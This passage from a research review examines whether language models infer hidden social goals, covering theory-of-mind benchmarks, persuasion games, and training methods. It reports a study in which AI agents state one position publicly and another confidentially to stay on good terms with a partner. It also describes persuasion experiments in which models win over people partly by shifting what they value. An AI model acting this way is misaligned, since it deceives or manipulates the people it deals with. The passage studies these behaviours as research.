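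Hu and colleagues also warn that questions designed to trick models may measure general reasoning more than theory of mind. That concern applies to DialToM, whose wrong continuations closely resemble the right ones. A model might understand the client who drinks and still be bad at telling four similar conversations apart.

### In defence of the profile

A defender of profiles could reply that the profile the two managers share is just incomplete. Wanting to run the next product and wanting to avoid blame are both desires, so a profile could list them. The profile of the client who drinks already includes the aim of fitting in with friends, which is social and will outlast the conversation. So the fault may lie in how people and models fill in profiles rather than in the format.

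The instructions used for *DialToM* support this reply. GPT-4o filled in each profile by imagining itself as the speaker at that point in the conversation and answering set questions. The question for desire was "What do you want to do?" and the one for intention was "What will you do?" Anyone answering for the manager would naturally say she wants to get the fault fixed. GPT-4o would have answered differently for the two managers if it had been asked, "What do you want people to believe about you a month from now?"

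Models may also describe mental states too broadly. In an exploratory comparison, Gemini 3 Pro judged how closely statements by other models matched statements people wrote about the same conversations. GPT-5 scored 2.03 out of 3 for tracing the mental state to the same cause, but only 1.53 for being equally specific. The models' statements tended to be more general than people's. "She wants recognition" might be true of both managers, but it wouldn't help predict how either would react to the director's suggestion about the minutes.

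Adding the right line to a profile doesn't help if a model fills it in badly. Trust is the only one of DialToM's six lines that is about a relationship, and several strong models inferred it least accurately. GPT-5 scored 84% on trust and at least 95% on each of the others. Rivalry could well be even harder to infer, because people have more reason to hide it.

Even an accurate list of long-term desires may not be enough, because the profile also has to connect the remark with the desire it serves. For example, it could give the manager's intention as "I will mention March so that the director sees that I spot trouble early." An ordinary profile can include that sentence, but whoever writes it has already inferred the larger goal, so the profile only records the inference.

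To find out how much of the problem lies in filling in the profile, researchers could write two sets of profiles, one from the usual questions and one from questions about audience, relationships and long-term aims. They could then ask people and models to predict how each manager will react when the director wants March left out of the minutes. If the fuller profiles helped people but not models, the problem would lie in the models' reasoning, and better questions alone wouldn't fix it.

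## Do models use these goals when they take part in a conversation?

Suppose a language model is taking the minutes at the manager's meeting when the director says, "Let's keep March out of this." The model might correctly explain why the manager mentioned March if asked. Since nobody asks, it has to notice that her reason matters, decide whether to check with her, and find words that won't embarrass her in front of her rival.

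Answering questions about a scene and taking part in it are different tests, and a model can pass either one and fail the other. It might infer the manager's goal when asked but ignore it when writing the minutes. Or it might send her a tactful private message without having inferred anything about her, because it would do the same for anyone whose remark it was about to delete.

### Persuading someone whose wishes are hidden

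In *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested models as participants in a persuasion game called MindGames. A persuader and a target discuss three proposals, such as three AI policies. Each proposal affects three things, such as safety, the speed of development and public trust. The persuader knows all nine of these facts, and the target knows five.

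Suppose the persuader wants proposal A. The target prefers C at first, but would prefer B if it knew everything. If the target dislikes fast development, the persuader can win by revealing that A slows development and C speeds it up. But if the persuader also reveals B's advantages, the target will choose B. Which facts the persuader should reveal depends on what the target already knows and wants. The persuader can see this information in one version of the game and has to ask for it in the other. The target is a program that answers such questions honestly, believes what it is told and always picks the option that suits it best.

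Revealing facts at random rarely works. Two of the nine facts are needed, two spoil the attempt and five make no difference. After n random picks, with repeats allowed, the chance of winning is:

P(win) = (7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2 × (6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first part is the chance of avoiding both spoiling facts. The part in brackets is the chance that the picks then include both needed facts. The result reaches its maximum of 7.5% at six picks.

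The 124 human participants won 29% of their games when they had to ask what the target knew and wanted, 11 percentage points more than o1-preview, a reasoning model from 2024. When players could see this information, o1-preview won 78% of its games and people won 22%. o1-preview's exact score when it had to ask is unclear. The 11-point gap implies about 18%, but Moore and colleagues also report that the model gained 68 points when it could see the target's wishes, which implies 10%.

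People asked about everything the target knew and wanted in about 40% of games, while no model did so in more than 23%. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, compared with 0.5 for people. Moore and colleagues suggest that people, unlike language models, have a causal model of other minds, which they use to work out what they need to find out.

Another of their results suggests a narrower problem, which is that o1-preview could use the target's answers well but often didn't seek them. When the rules made it choose on each turn between asking a question and revealing a fact, it won 80% of 20 games. Weaker models also asked more questions under these rules, but they didn't win more often.

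MindGames is much easier than dealing with the manager because the target is honest. If a model asked the manager what she wanted, she would be unlikely to say that she wanted to outrank her rival. The game tests whether a model realises that it needs to know someone's wishes, but not whether it can infer wishes that the person would rather hide.

### Persuading people without finding out what they want

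The same team's follow-up, *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, February 2026), tested o3, a reasoning model from 2025, first against the program and then against people. Some of these people played a role with assigned wishes, and others acted on their own wishes.

| Target | o3, wishes hidden | People, wishes hidden | o3, wishes shown | People, wishes shown |
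|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 6% | 29% | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned wishes | 51% | 34% | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own wishes | 43% | 37% | 94% | 54% |

When the target's wishes were hidden, o3's lead over human persuaders in the last two rows could be due to chance. Each score in those rows comes from only 18 to 62 games, because the researchers had to discard more than half of the games, mostly because the target's first choice didn't match the target's wishes.

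The rise from 6% to 51% is much too large to be chance, and o3 asked fewer questions (0.4 per game, down from 4.7). To explain the rise, the researchers calculated what the program would have chosen after each conversation with a role-playing target. When wishes were hidden, the program would have picked the persuader's proposal in only 2% of games, whether the persuader was o3 or a person, so most of the success didn't come from revealing the right facts.

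A persuader can win against a person in other ways. When two proposals looked equally good, the program always kept its first choice, while a person could switch as a favour to the persuader without giving anything up. A persuader can also change what a person values. In one conversation, o3 argued that tight safety controls often hide problems. People also said what they wanted without being asked, for example by asking which option was best for the environment. That would explain why persuaders asked less, but it can't explain most of the wins, because facts that suited those wishes should have convinced the program too.

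A model's success is evidence that it inferred the other party's goals only if it would have been less likely to succeed without inferring them. A persuader who knows nothing about the program's preferences will nearly always lose, so winning regularly is good evidence. But general arguments and a pleasant manner may be enough to persuade a person. If a model talked the manager into leaving March out of the minutes, she might have agreed just because the request sounded reasonable. Hidden-role games have the same problem, since a model can win them without understanding its opponents.

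A model's failure is also hard to interpret. In the follow-up, Moore and colleagues acknowledge that o3 may have lost to the program because o3 plans poorly over several turns, or because models learn mostly from cooperative conversations and the program never offers information unprompted.

### Choosing a remark and predicting its effects

*Understanding Mental States to Guide Social Influence in Multi-Person Group Dialogue* presents SocialMindChange, a test in which the model takes part in a group conversation. Each of its 1,200 social contexts has four characters and five linked scenes. The model plays a supportive guide who is trying to help one of the other characters, often with a competitive peer present. It chooses what the guide should say next, how and why each person's mental state will change, and which five-step plan would lead to the desired ending.

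The main result is that models averaged 22.4% and people 76.6%, a gap of 54.2 percentage points. The models gave about 71% fewer correct answers than people did.

The figure is a poor guide to current models because the nine models tested date from 2023 and 2024, and several are small. The best, GPT-4o, scored 48.9%, about 28 points below people. DeepSeek-V2 scored 4.2%, far below what guessing usually gives on a multiple-choice test, so it may have had trouble with the answer format. The published totals also seem to contain errors. Llama 3.1 70B's total rises by 7.9 points with step-by-step reasoning, although none of its eight component scores rises by more than 5.2. Recalculating the averages from the components still leaves the models about 51 points behind people.

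GPT-4o scored 62 to 77% on choosing the guide's next remark, not far below people, who scored 73 to 86%. It scored only 33 to 41% on predicting and explaining the effects of remarks and choosing long plans, compared with 75 to 79% for people. It could usually pick a suitable remark but often couldn't work out how it would affect the others in the room. In the manager's meeting, such a model might choose a gracious remark without foreseeing that her rival would hear it as taking her side.

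Longer stories made this harder. In stories with seven scenes, GPT-4o was right about only 21% of the changes between the third and fourth scenes. When the researchers removed the last three scenes, its score rose to 35%. It still had the first four scenes, so the later ones had apparently made it less accurate. This gives some support to the idea that models lose track of evidence in long conversations.

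The model is given a role in the conversation, but every question is multiple choice, so it never writes dialogue or has to deal with an unexpected reply.

### Controlling what others see

Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues had models change characters' beliefs through actions in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026). For example, a model might have to make Liam believe that Ava is in the break room when she isn't. The model can move objects and send characters in and out of rooms, so it could let Liam see Ava in the break room, send him away, and then move her. Harder tasks combine several goals or involve beliefs about other people's beliefs.

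GPT-5 succeeded on about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to outperform the human participants. For each task, Slater and colleagues also wrote a story in which the goal had already been met, and asked the models what each character believed. The table compares results on the two tests for the 440 tasks that involved a false belief.

| Model | Answered every question about the story correctly | Brought the beliefs about |
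|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.7% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 80.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.1% | 33.6% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the four models at answering questions and the worst at acting. GPT-5 did about equally well on both tests, but it completed 74 tasks after failing the matching questions and failed 62 after passing them. So its answers about a scene were a poor guide to whether it could act successfully in the same situation.

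Slater and colleagues also found that GPT-5's success rate varied more than people's across five settings, including a hospital and a wedding reception. It typically varied by about 5 points, compared with 1 point for people. But with 120 tasks in each setting, chance alone could produce nearly 4 points of variation, so the difference is uncertain.

GPT-5 is newer than o3, but its task also left out the step at which o3 failed, which was finding out what someone wants. The instructions specify which beliefs to create, the characters go wherever the model sends them, and their beliefs depend only on what they have seen or heard. The task is therefore more like MindGames when the model is shown the target's wishes. Serving an image goal requires making someone believe something, and GPT-5 can evidently do that in a simple world, but the task doesn't test whether it can recognise a goal like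 the manager's.

### Does the model notice who has power?

Status goals depend on rank, which people often leave unstated. In *Know Your Place*, Tian, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adapt to implied power in Chinese. They rewrote each of 500 neutral questions in eight styles. For instance, a complaint about a faulty online purchase became a frightened plea from a "panicking novice" or a string of insults and demands from an "angry boss". In the implicit condition, the model received only the message. In the explicit condition, it also received a description of the sender and advice on how to respond. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the replies from 1 to 5.

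| Style of message | GPT-4o, implicit | GPT-4o, explicit | Kimi-K2, implicit | Kimi-K2, explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry boss | 1.64 | 3.48 | 1.89 | 4.97 |
| Arrogant boss | 2.59 | 4.86 | 4.65 | 4.98 |
| Angry director | 2.23 | 2.44 | 4.70 | 5.00 |
| Panicking novice | 2.07 | 4.22 | 4.34 | 5.00 |

Tian and colleagues conclude that models can adapt but don't do so unprompted, especially when the sender is powerful. The finding that they can adapt is partly built into the test, because the explicit prompt reveals much of what the judge rewards. To score well with the angry boss, a reply has to apologise unconditionally, be as short as possible and explain nothing. A model that offered a polite explanation might have detected the sender's tone but favoured a different response to it.

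The scores don't support the second part. The angry boss was unusually difficult, but the sender's power made little difference overall. Averaged over the six main models, the gap between the two conditions was 1.25 points for the four high-power styles and 1.60 for the four low-power ones. Without instructions, the models scored about 2.9 with powerful senders and 3.1 with the others.

"Power" also has a narrow meaning here. A message counts as high-power if it gives orders or makes demands without being polite. A furious customer with no authority could write one, and the director in the manager's meeting may speak too gently to meet the definition.

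Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, found that stated rank affects how often models defer to each other. He had two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from 2025, rate the same film review, see each other's ratings and decide whether to change their own. As equals, they moved towards their partner's rating in 42% and 44% of trials. When the prompts called one a senior expert and team leader and the other a junior trainee, the senior copy moved in 24% of trials and the junior one in 59%. In a pilot that only described their credentials, the difference was 6 percentage points and could have been due to chance. Barkett suggests that models treat a stated rank as an instruction about whose judgement to follow, but don't respond to subtler signs of status as people do.

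He also concludes that ability matters more than rank, because the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo gave way to GPT-4.1 nano in at least 74% of trials whatever their ranks. But with equal ranks, the stronger model gave way to the weaker one almost as often, in 76% of trials. Both rates may be high simply because the two models are different. Two copies of the same model probably give identical ratings more often than two different models do, and a model can't move towards a rating it already shares.

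Deferring to a senior partner doesn't show that a model wants status. The junior copy may just have been following its instructions, and the senior copy gained nothing by standing firm.

### In public and off the record

A July 2026 experiment comes closer to testing an image goal. In *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, Ghaffarizadeh, Izadkhah and colleagues (2026) had pairs of AI agents debate decisions such as whether to submit a research paper early. On every turn, each agent gave one answer that its partner would see and another that it was told would stay confidential. In some debates, one agent had a reason to stay on good terms with the other, such as a future grant application. Nobody told it to agree or please anyone.

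The agent's public and confidential positions differed about 3% of the time without such pressure and about 40% of the time with it. In its confidential answers, the agent sometimes gave a risk to its career as the reason for agreeing in public. This rate of disagreement between the two positions varied widely among the ten models. When the pressure came from the pair's past dealings, it was 92% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 60% for GPT-5.4 and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6.

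The promise of confidentiality alone can't explain the increase, because the agents received the same promise in the debates without pressure. But Ghaffarizadeh and colleagues don't treat the confidential answers as the models' real beliefs. A model playing a junior researcher may write private doubts because a junior researcher in a story would have them.

Either way, models can produce speech shaped by how it will look to someone important. This doesn't prove that they can infer the goal behind such speech when someone else is speaking. Stories and advice columns contain many junior employees who agree with the boss and complain later, so a model could learn to write both the agreement and the complaint without being able to tell from the agreement alone whether it was sincere.

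Researchers could turn these debates into a test of recognition, in which another model reads only the public statements and predicts which agents took a different position privately. The debates without pressure would supply the sincere statements the test needs.

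## What helps models infer these goals?

If a model has mistaken the manager's remark about March for simple relief, researchers could give it her comments from earlier meetings, show it how an experienced colleague reads the remark, let it reason for longer, or have it write down what each person in the room knows and wants. They have tried versions of all four methods. Most raise scores, but a score can rise without the model getting better at inferring goals.

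### Finding the earlier evidence

Lin and colleagues, who made the MISID test from deception games, also built FRACTAM, a three-step method to help models with the test.

1. **Separate the observations.** A model describes the pictures and the sound in words, each on its own and apart from the transcript, so that a player's claims can't colour the description of how the player looks or sounds.
2. **Retrieve earlier facts.** The system searches the game so far for moments that resemble the current one in wording or meaning, and another model picks the most relevant.
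3. **Build a chain of evidence.** The reasoning model links the current and earlier facts in writing, then has to base its answer on that chain.

| Average of ten models | Without FRACTAM | With FRACTAM |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden intent | 34.2% | 42.8% |
| Player's identity | 45.1% | 53.3% |
| Truth or lie | 44.3% | 49.9% |
| Emotion | 81.7% | 83.0% |

Nine of the ten models improved on hidden intent. GPT-5.1 gained the most, from 36.5% to 52.8%, while Grok-4-Fast fell from 40.9% to 40.0%. Emotion scores barely changed, possibly because a player's mood is visible in the moment, while the purpose of a remark depends on what happened earlier.

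However, the higher intent scores may be a result of the scoring method. MISID caps intent scores, so better guesses about a player's side or lies raise them automatically. The models that improved most on identity also tended to improve most on intent (correlation 0.81). Lin and colleagues didn't test FRACTAM's three steps separately. The first probably contributed least, because the models already had written descriptions of the players' behaviour without FRACTAM.

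In the manager's case, a search like this should find her remarks about March at the last two meetings. It would be worse at finding the meetings where she could have mentioned March and didn't. It might also miss an announcement that the director will soon choose someone to run the next product, because the announcement has no obvious connection with a fault.

### Telling the model what the remark means

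For 216 questions about the palace drama, Kang and colleagues gave models an excerpt from the expert commentator's analysis. This raised Gemma-4-31B's score from 65.7% to 85.2% and the small Qwen3-8B's from 40.7% to 60.6%. But the excerpt explains what the speaker is implying and how the listeners understand it, which is largely what the questions test. The experiment therefore measures how well a model can use an interpretation it is given rather than whether it can form one itself.

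Even so, Qwen3-8B did worse when it was nearly given the answer than Gemma did without that help. Some of a small model's errors must come after the inference, when it has to match an interpretation to one of the options.

Models did worse with general advice than with none. Given the textbook definition of mock politeness mentioned earlier, Gemma lost 4.6 points, Qwen3-8B lost 11.5 and a specially trained version of Qwen3-8B lost 15.8. One possible reason is that, according to the definition, the speaker really intends to attack or manipulate, and listeners usually understand this. In this drama, some compliments are sincere, and some listeners miss the insult completely. A model that took the definition as a description of the scene would get both kinds of case wrong.

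### Training on an expert's readings

Kang and colleagues also turned the same commentary into 338 worked examples for training, each with five parts. An example based on the congratulation to Fucha would include the quoted evidence, the contradiction between the speaker's feelings and her words, a list of who understood (the Empress did, the less astute consort didn't), the speaker's intent, and the answer.

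After learning from these examples, Qwen3-8B practised on questions and received a reward for each attempt:

reward = answer + 0.3 × mismatch + 0.3 × listeners − 0.5 × format error

"Answer" is 1 if the model chose the right option. "Mismatch" is 1 if it correctly judged whether the speaker's feelings match the words. "Listeners" is the share of listeners whose understanding it judged correctly. A model that got the answer right, the mismatch wrong and two out of three listeners right would score 1 + 0 + 0.2 = 1.2.

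In the full method, the model also answered each training question 16 times. If it usually failed a question but did better than guessing, it saw the worked example for that question more often in the next round.

| Stage of training | Multiple-choice questions |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B before training | 36.8% |
| After the worked examples | 52.3% |
| After one round of rewarded practice | 55.7% |
| After the full method | 67.0% |

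The final score matches that of the much larger Kimi-K2.6 (66.8%). But when the model had to describe every listener's reaction in its own words, training raised its score only from 26.9% to 27.4%. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave it 31.0% both before and after training.

It is therefore unclear what the model learned. As a control, Kang and colleagues replaced the reasoning in the worked examples with placeholders and kept the format. The model still improved about three-quarters as much as it did with the complete examples, so most of the gain didn't depend on explanations of anyone's behaviour. The explanations did add about five points, and examples based on the commentary worked better than examples with reasoning written by Kimi-K2.6 for the same questions (55.6% against 49.5%).

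The training and test questions come from different episodes but share a cast and a commentator, so the model could have learned what this commentator tends to say. Its accuracy held steady when Kang and colleagues changed the characters' names, so it hadn't just memorised facts about named characters. Its accuracy did depend heavily on the prompt. It scored 74.5% on the 216 questions with the answer format used in training and 59.3% with the ordinary one.

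Some of the skill carried over to other tests without further training.

| Test | Before training | After the full method |
|---|---|---|
| Implied meaning, Chinese | 65.8% | 66.3% |
| Implied meaning, English | 65.6% | 67.1% |
| Chinese sarcasm, topic given | 42.8% | 47.7% |
| Chinese sarcasm, topic removed | 45.9% | 51.9% |
| English sarcasm, single texts | 28.1% | 31.4% |
| English sarcasm, choosing from a pair | 82.0% | 86.0% |

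The gains on implied meaning were about two questions out of 300 in Chinese and five in English. Scores on sarcasm improved more, perhaps because sarcasm also involves a conflict between feelings and wording. But sarcastic people usually want others to notice the sarcasm, while the consort who congratulates Fucha wants to be able to deny what she is implying. None of these tests includes questions about rank or image.

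### Thinking for longer

Kang and colleagues also varied how much three models reasoned before answering. The table gives overall scores, including the free-text questions.

| Model | No reasoning | Low | Middle setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 58.4% | 61.1% | 65.5% | 68.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 63.4% | 63.4% | 61.6% | 62.3% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.6% | 54.6% | 54.1% | 52.1% |

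Extra reasoning can help a lot with questions like these, but it depends on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained ten points, which is too much to be chance. Qwen3.8-Max gained nothing, and Qwen3.8-27B did best with a little reasoning.

More reasoning can also lower models' scores on theory-of-mind tests. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) reports that o3 and o4-mini did worse when pushed to reason harder, and that limiting the length of models' reasoning raised scores.

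This can happen when a model considers an implied meaning and then rejects it in favour of the literal one, which *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) found reasoning models often do. For example, "Some of the team read the warning" normally implies that not all of them did, but the literal meaning allows that they all did. A model that treated the manager's remark this way would consider why she mentioned March, then conclude that she was only giving a date and thanking the team. The finding may not apply to her remark, because what she implies depends on who is in the room, while "some" implies "not all" by a convention of the language.

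### Writing down what people think and want

A model can also build an explicit description of the people involved. The simplest kind is a mental-state profile. *Infusing Theory of Mind into Socially Intelligent LLM Agents* tests whether these profiles make models better at conversation, using Sotopia, a set of simulated social situations in which each speaker has a private goal. For example, two friends are camping in the cold with only one blanket, and one wants to keep it while the other wants to share it.

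In the ToMAgent method, a model writes two possible profiles of the mental states involved before speaking, then two possible remarks for each profile. It simulates up to four more turns of conversation after each remark, and another model scores how well both speakers achieve their goals. The profiles and remarks that lead to the best conversations become training examples. After training, the model writes a profile and a remark without simulating any conversation.

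The table shows results on Sotopia's hardest situations. Goal scores run from 0 to 10, and relationship scores, which measure the effect on the pair's relationship, run from −5 to 5.

| Version | Goal, Qwen2.5-7B | Relationship, Qwen2.5-7B | Goal, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 5.26 | 0.58 | 4.22 |
| Untrained, but told to write profiles | 5.86 | 2.17 | 4.80 |
| Trained on remarks only | 5.70 | 1.36 | 4.85 |
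| Trained on profiles only | 6.30 | 2.40 | 5.06 |
| Trained on both (ToMAgent) | 6.32 | 2.33 | 5.68 |

Telling the model to write a profile helped even without training. For Qwen2.5-7B, training on profiles alone did as well on goals as training on both. Training also led the model to write more about intentions and less about emotions in its profiles.

But the profiles might help without being accurate. ToMAgent keeps the profiles that lead to successful conversations, whether or not they match the speaker's true mental state. Writing any profile may make a model's replies take more account of the other person. The scores in the table also come from conversations between two copies of the same model, and ToMAgent's advantage over prompting shrank when the partner was an untrained model. Averaged over four partners, the 7B model's own goal score was 4.29 with ToMAgent and 4.02 with prompting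 alone, while the 3B model scored slightly lower with ToMAgent (3.77 against 3.85).

In one Sotopia situation, someone who can't pay their bills meets a friend who wants to help. The person has a private image goal, which is to keep their pride if the friend offers money. A profile that read "Worried about bills, wants help" would be reasonable but would miss this goal. The friend could still succeed through ordinary tact, by calling the money a loan. Since Sotopia records each speaker's private goal, researchers could check how often the profiles mention it. That would be better evidence of inference than the conversation's outcome.

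### Recording who saw what

*Social World Models* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a fuller description that covers everyone in a scene. A language model breaks a story into steps and, for each one, records the situation and what each person observes, feels and does. In the paper's example, Mia has told her daughter Isla not to play video games, then walks into the hall and finds her playing. For that step, the model records that Isla is nervous, that Mia sees the game and is disappointed, and that Mia leaves. For the manager's meeting, such a record would include the director's presence.

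Adding these records to the original stories raised seven models' average score on each of the five tests that Zhou and colleagues used. The largest gain was on FANToM, a test about conversations that people join and leave, where the average rose from 38.5% to 49.6%. Some strong models scored slightly lower on individual tests. For example, OpenAI's o3 fell from 93.0% to 91.0% on HiToM, a test of nested beliefs.

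Two findings suggest that the records help because they organise the information, not because a capable model put the answers in them for weaker models. The model writing the records never saw the questions, and records written by o3-mini, which scored only 82% on one of the tests, raised the stronger o1's score from 84% to 94%.

However, the tests are mostly about who believes what, and simple tricks can solve some of them. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (Zhong, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined eight theory-of-mind datasets and found four that could be solved this way, including three of the five that Zhou and colleagues used. On HiToM, one rule about where an object was when a certain character left the room gives the right answer 95% of the time. Of the five tests, only MMToM-QA passed this examination. It includes questions about goals as well as beliefs, and the records raised the average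 score on it by just 2.8 points.

Zhou and colleagues also used the records in Sotopia conversations. An agent drafted an action, a second model predicted how the situation would develop, and the agent could then revise its draft. Goal scores rose by up to 18%. The benefit was larger when the speakers' aims conflicted, which is encouraging for cases like the manager's, where a rival is listening. But the baseline agents in the main comparison couldn't revise their drafts, so the chance to revise could account for part of the gain. At least one pairing of models did worse with the prediction than without it.

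### Practising on people who resist

A model that practises on agreeable partners may learn to succeed without understanding anyone. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Training Against Soft Users*, try to prevent this with a method called mentalized adversarial self-play. One model tries to persuade, comfort or bargain with another, which learns to resist when it has good reason to. The resisting model has a changing mental state made up of a belief, a desire and an intention, plus numbers for how receptive, committed and positive it is. The persuader has to estimate this state from the conversation and earns:

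reward = progress − 0.25 × error in its estimate

Progress means that the other party moves from their starting state towards a target state. In the charity conversations described earlier, a person in the target state trusts the charity, wants to help children and intends to donate.

In 99 of these conversations with a resistant partner, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way succeeded 78.8% of the time, compared with 57.6% for the version trained only on human conversations. The full method also included guidance on how to open the conversation and when to ask for the donation, and the ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) show how much this guidance mattered.

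| | Without the guidance | With the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| No self-play | 57.6% | 61.6% |
| Self-play | 62.6% | 78.8% |

Self-play added only 5 points by itself but 17 combined with the guidance. Perhaps a model that has practised on difficult partners is better at following a plan for persuading them.

It is unclear whether better inference contributed to this result. The ablation study doesn't remove the penalty for misjudging the partner, so the penalty's effect is unknown. The "true" mental state is also an estimate, made by a model trained on GPT-4o's labels. People who checked 160 of those labels found them plausible, rating the written parts about 4.6 out of 5 on average. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't compared their profiles with less structured descriptions or tested the method with real users. The target state also doesn't include the reason someone donates.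 A person who gives money to look generous in front of the persuader would count as a complete success, whether or not the model inferred that motive.

### Rewarding correct inferences

The clearest evidence that training can improve inference comes from an experiment that scored inference directly. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) first rewarded small models only for winning games such as Werewolf and Avalon. The results were erratic. In Werewolf, the success rate reached 88% during training but ended at 38%.

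After training that rewarded models for correctly naming players' hidden sides, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in Avalon rose from about 55% to 78%. Calling everyone good in a five-player game would score 60%, so the model started no better than that baseline and ended well above it.

Training also helped the model use evidence that built up over time. Before training, its F1 score for identifying the wolves in Werewolf fell from 0.42 on the first day of a game to 0.34 on the third, although it had heard much more by then. After training, the score rose from 0.53 to 0.75 over the same period. Training can therefore at least partly fix a model's tendency to lose track of evidence in a long conversation. However, the other players in these experiments were also language models, so the trained model may have learned to recognize signs of deception that are specific to language models.

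The quality of the training questions matters a lot. When Zhong and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a dataset with shortcuts, its accuracy rose from 62% to about 95% on similar questions but fell from 44% to about 35% on HiToM. Shortcuts may partly explain why *Small LLMs Do Not Learn a Generalizable Theory of Mind* (2025) reached such a pessimistic conclusion about this kind of training. On a dataset without obvious shortcuts, rewarding the model for reasoning its way to correct answers raised its score from 46% to 89%, six points more than training it on the answers alone. On questions about characters' attitudes, its score rose from 36% to 76%. Zhong and colleagues also found that questions about intentions are harder to solve with shortcuts than questions about where someone thinks an object is.

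Training a model to recognise status goals in the same way would require thousands of remarks with known goals, and role cards don't supply those goals. If the answers came from one commentator, or from readers who tend to see ambition everywhere, the model would be rewarded for inferring ambition everywhere too.
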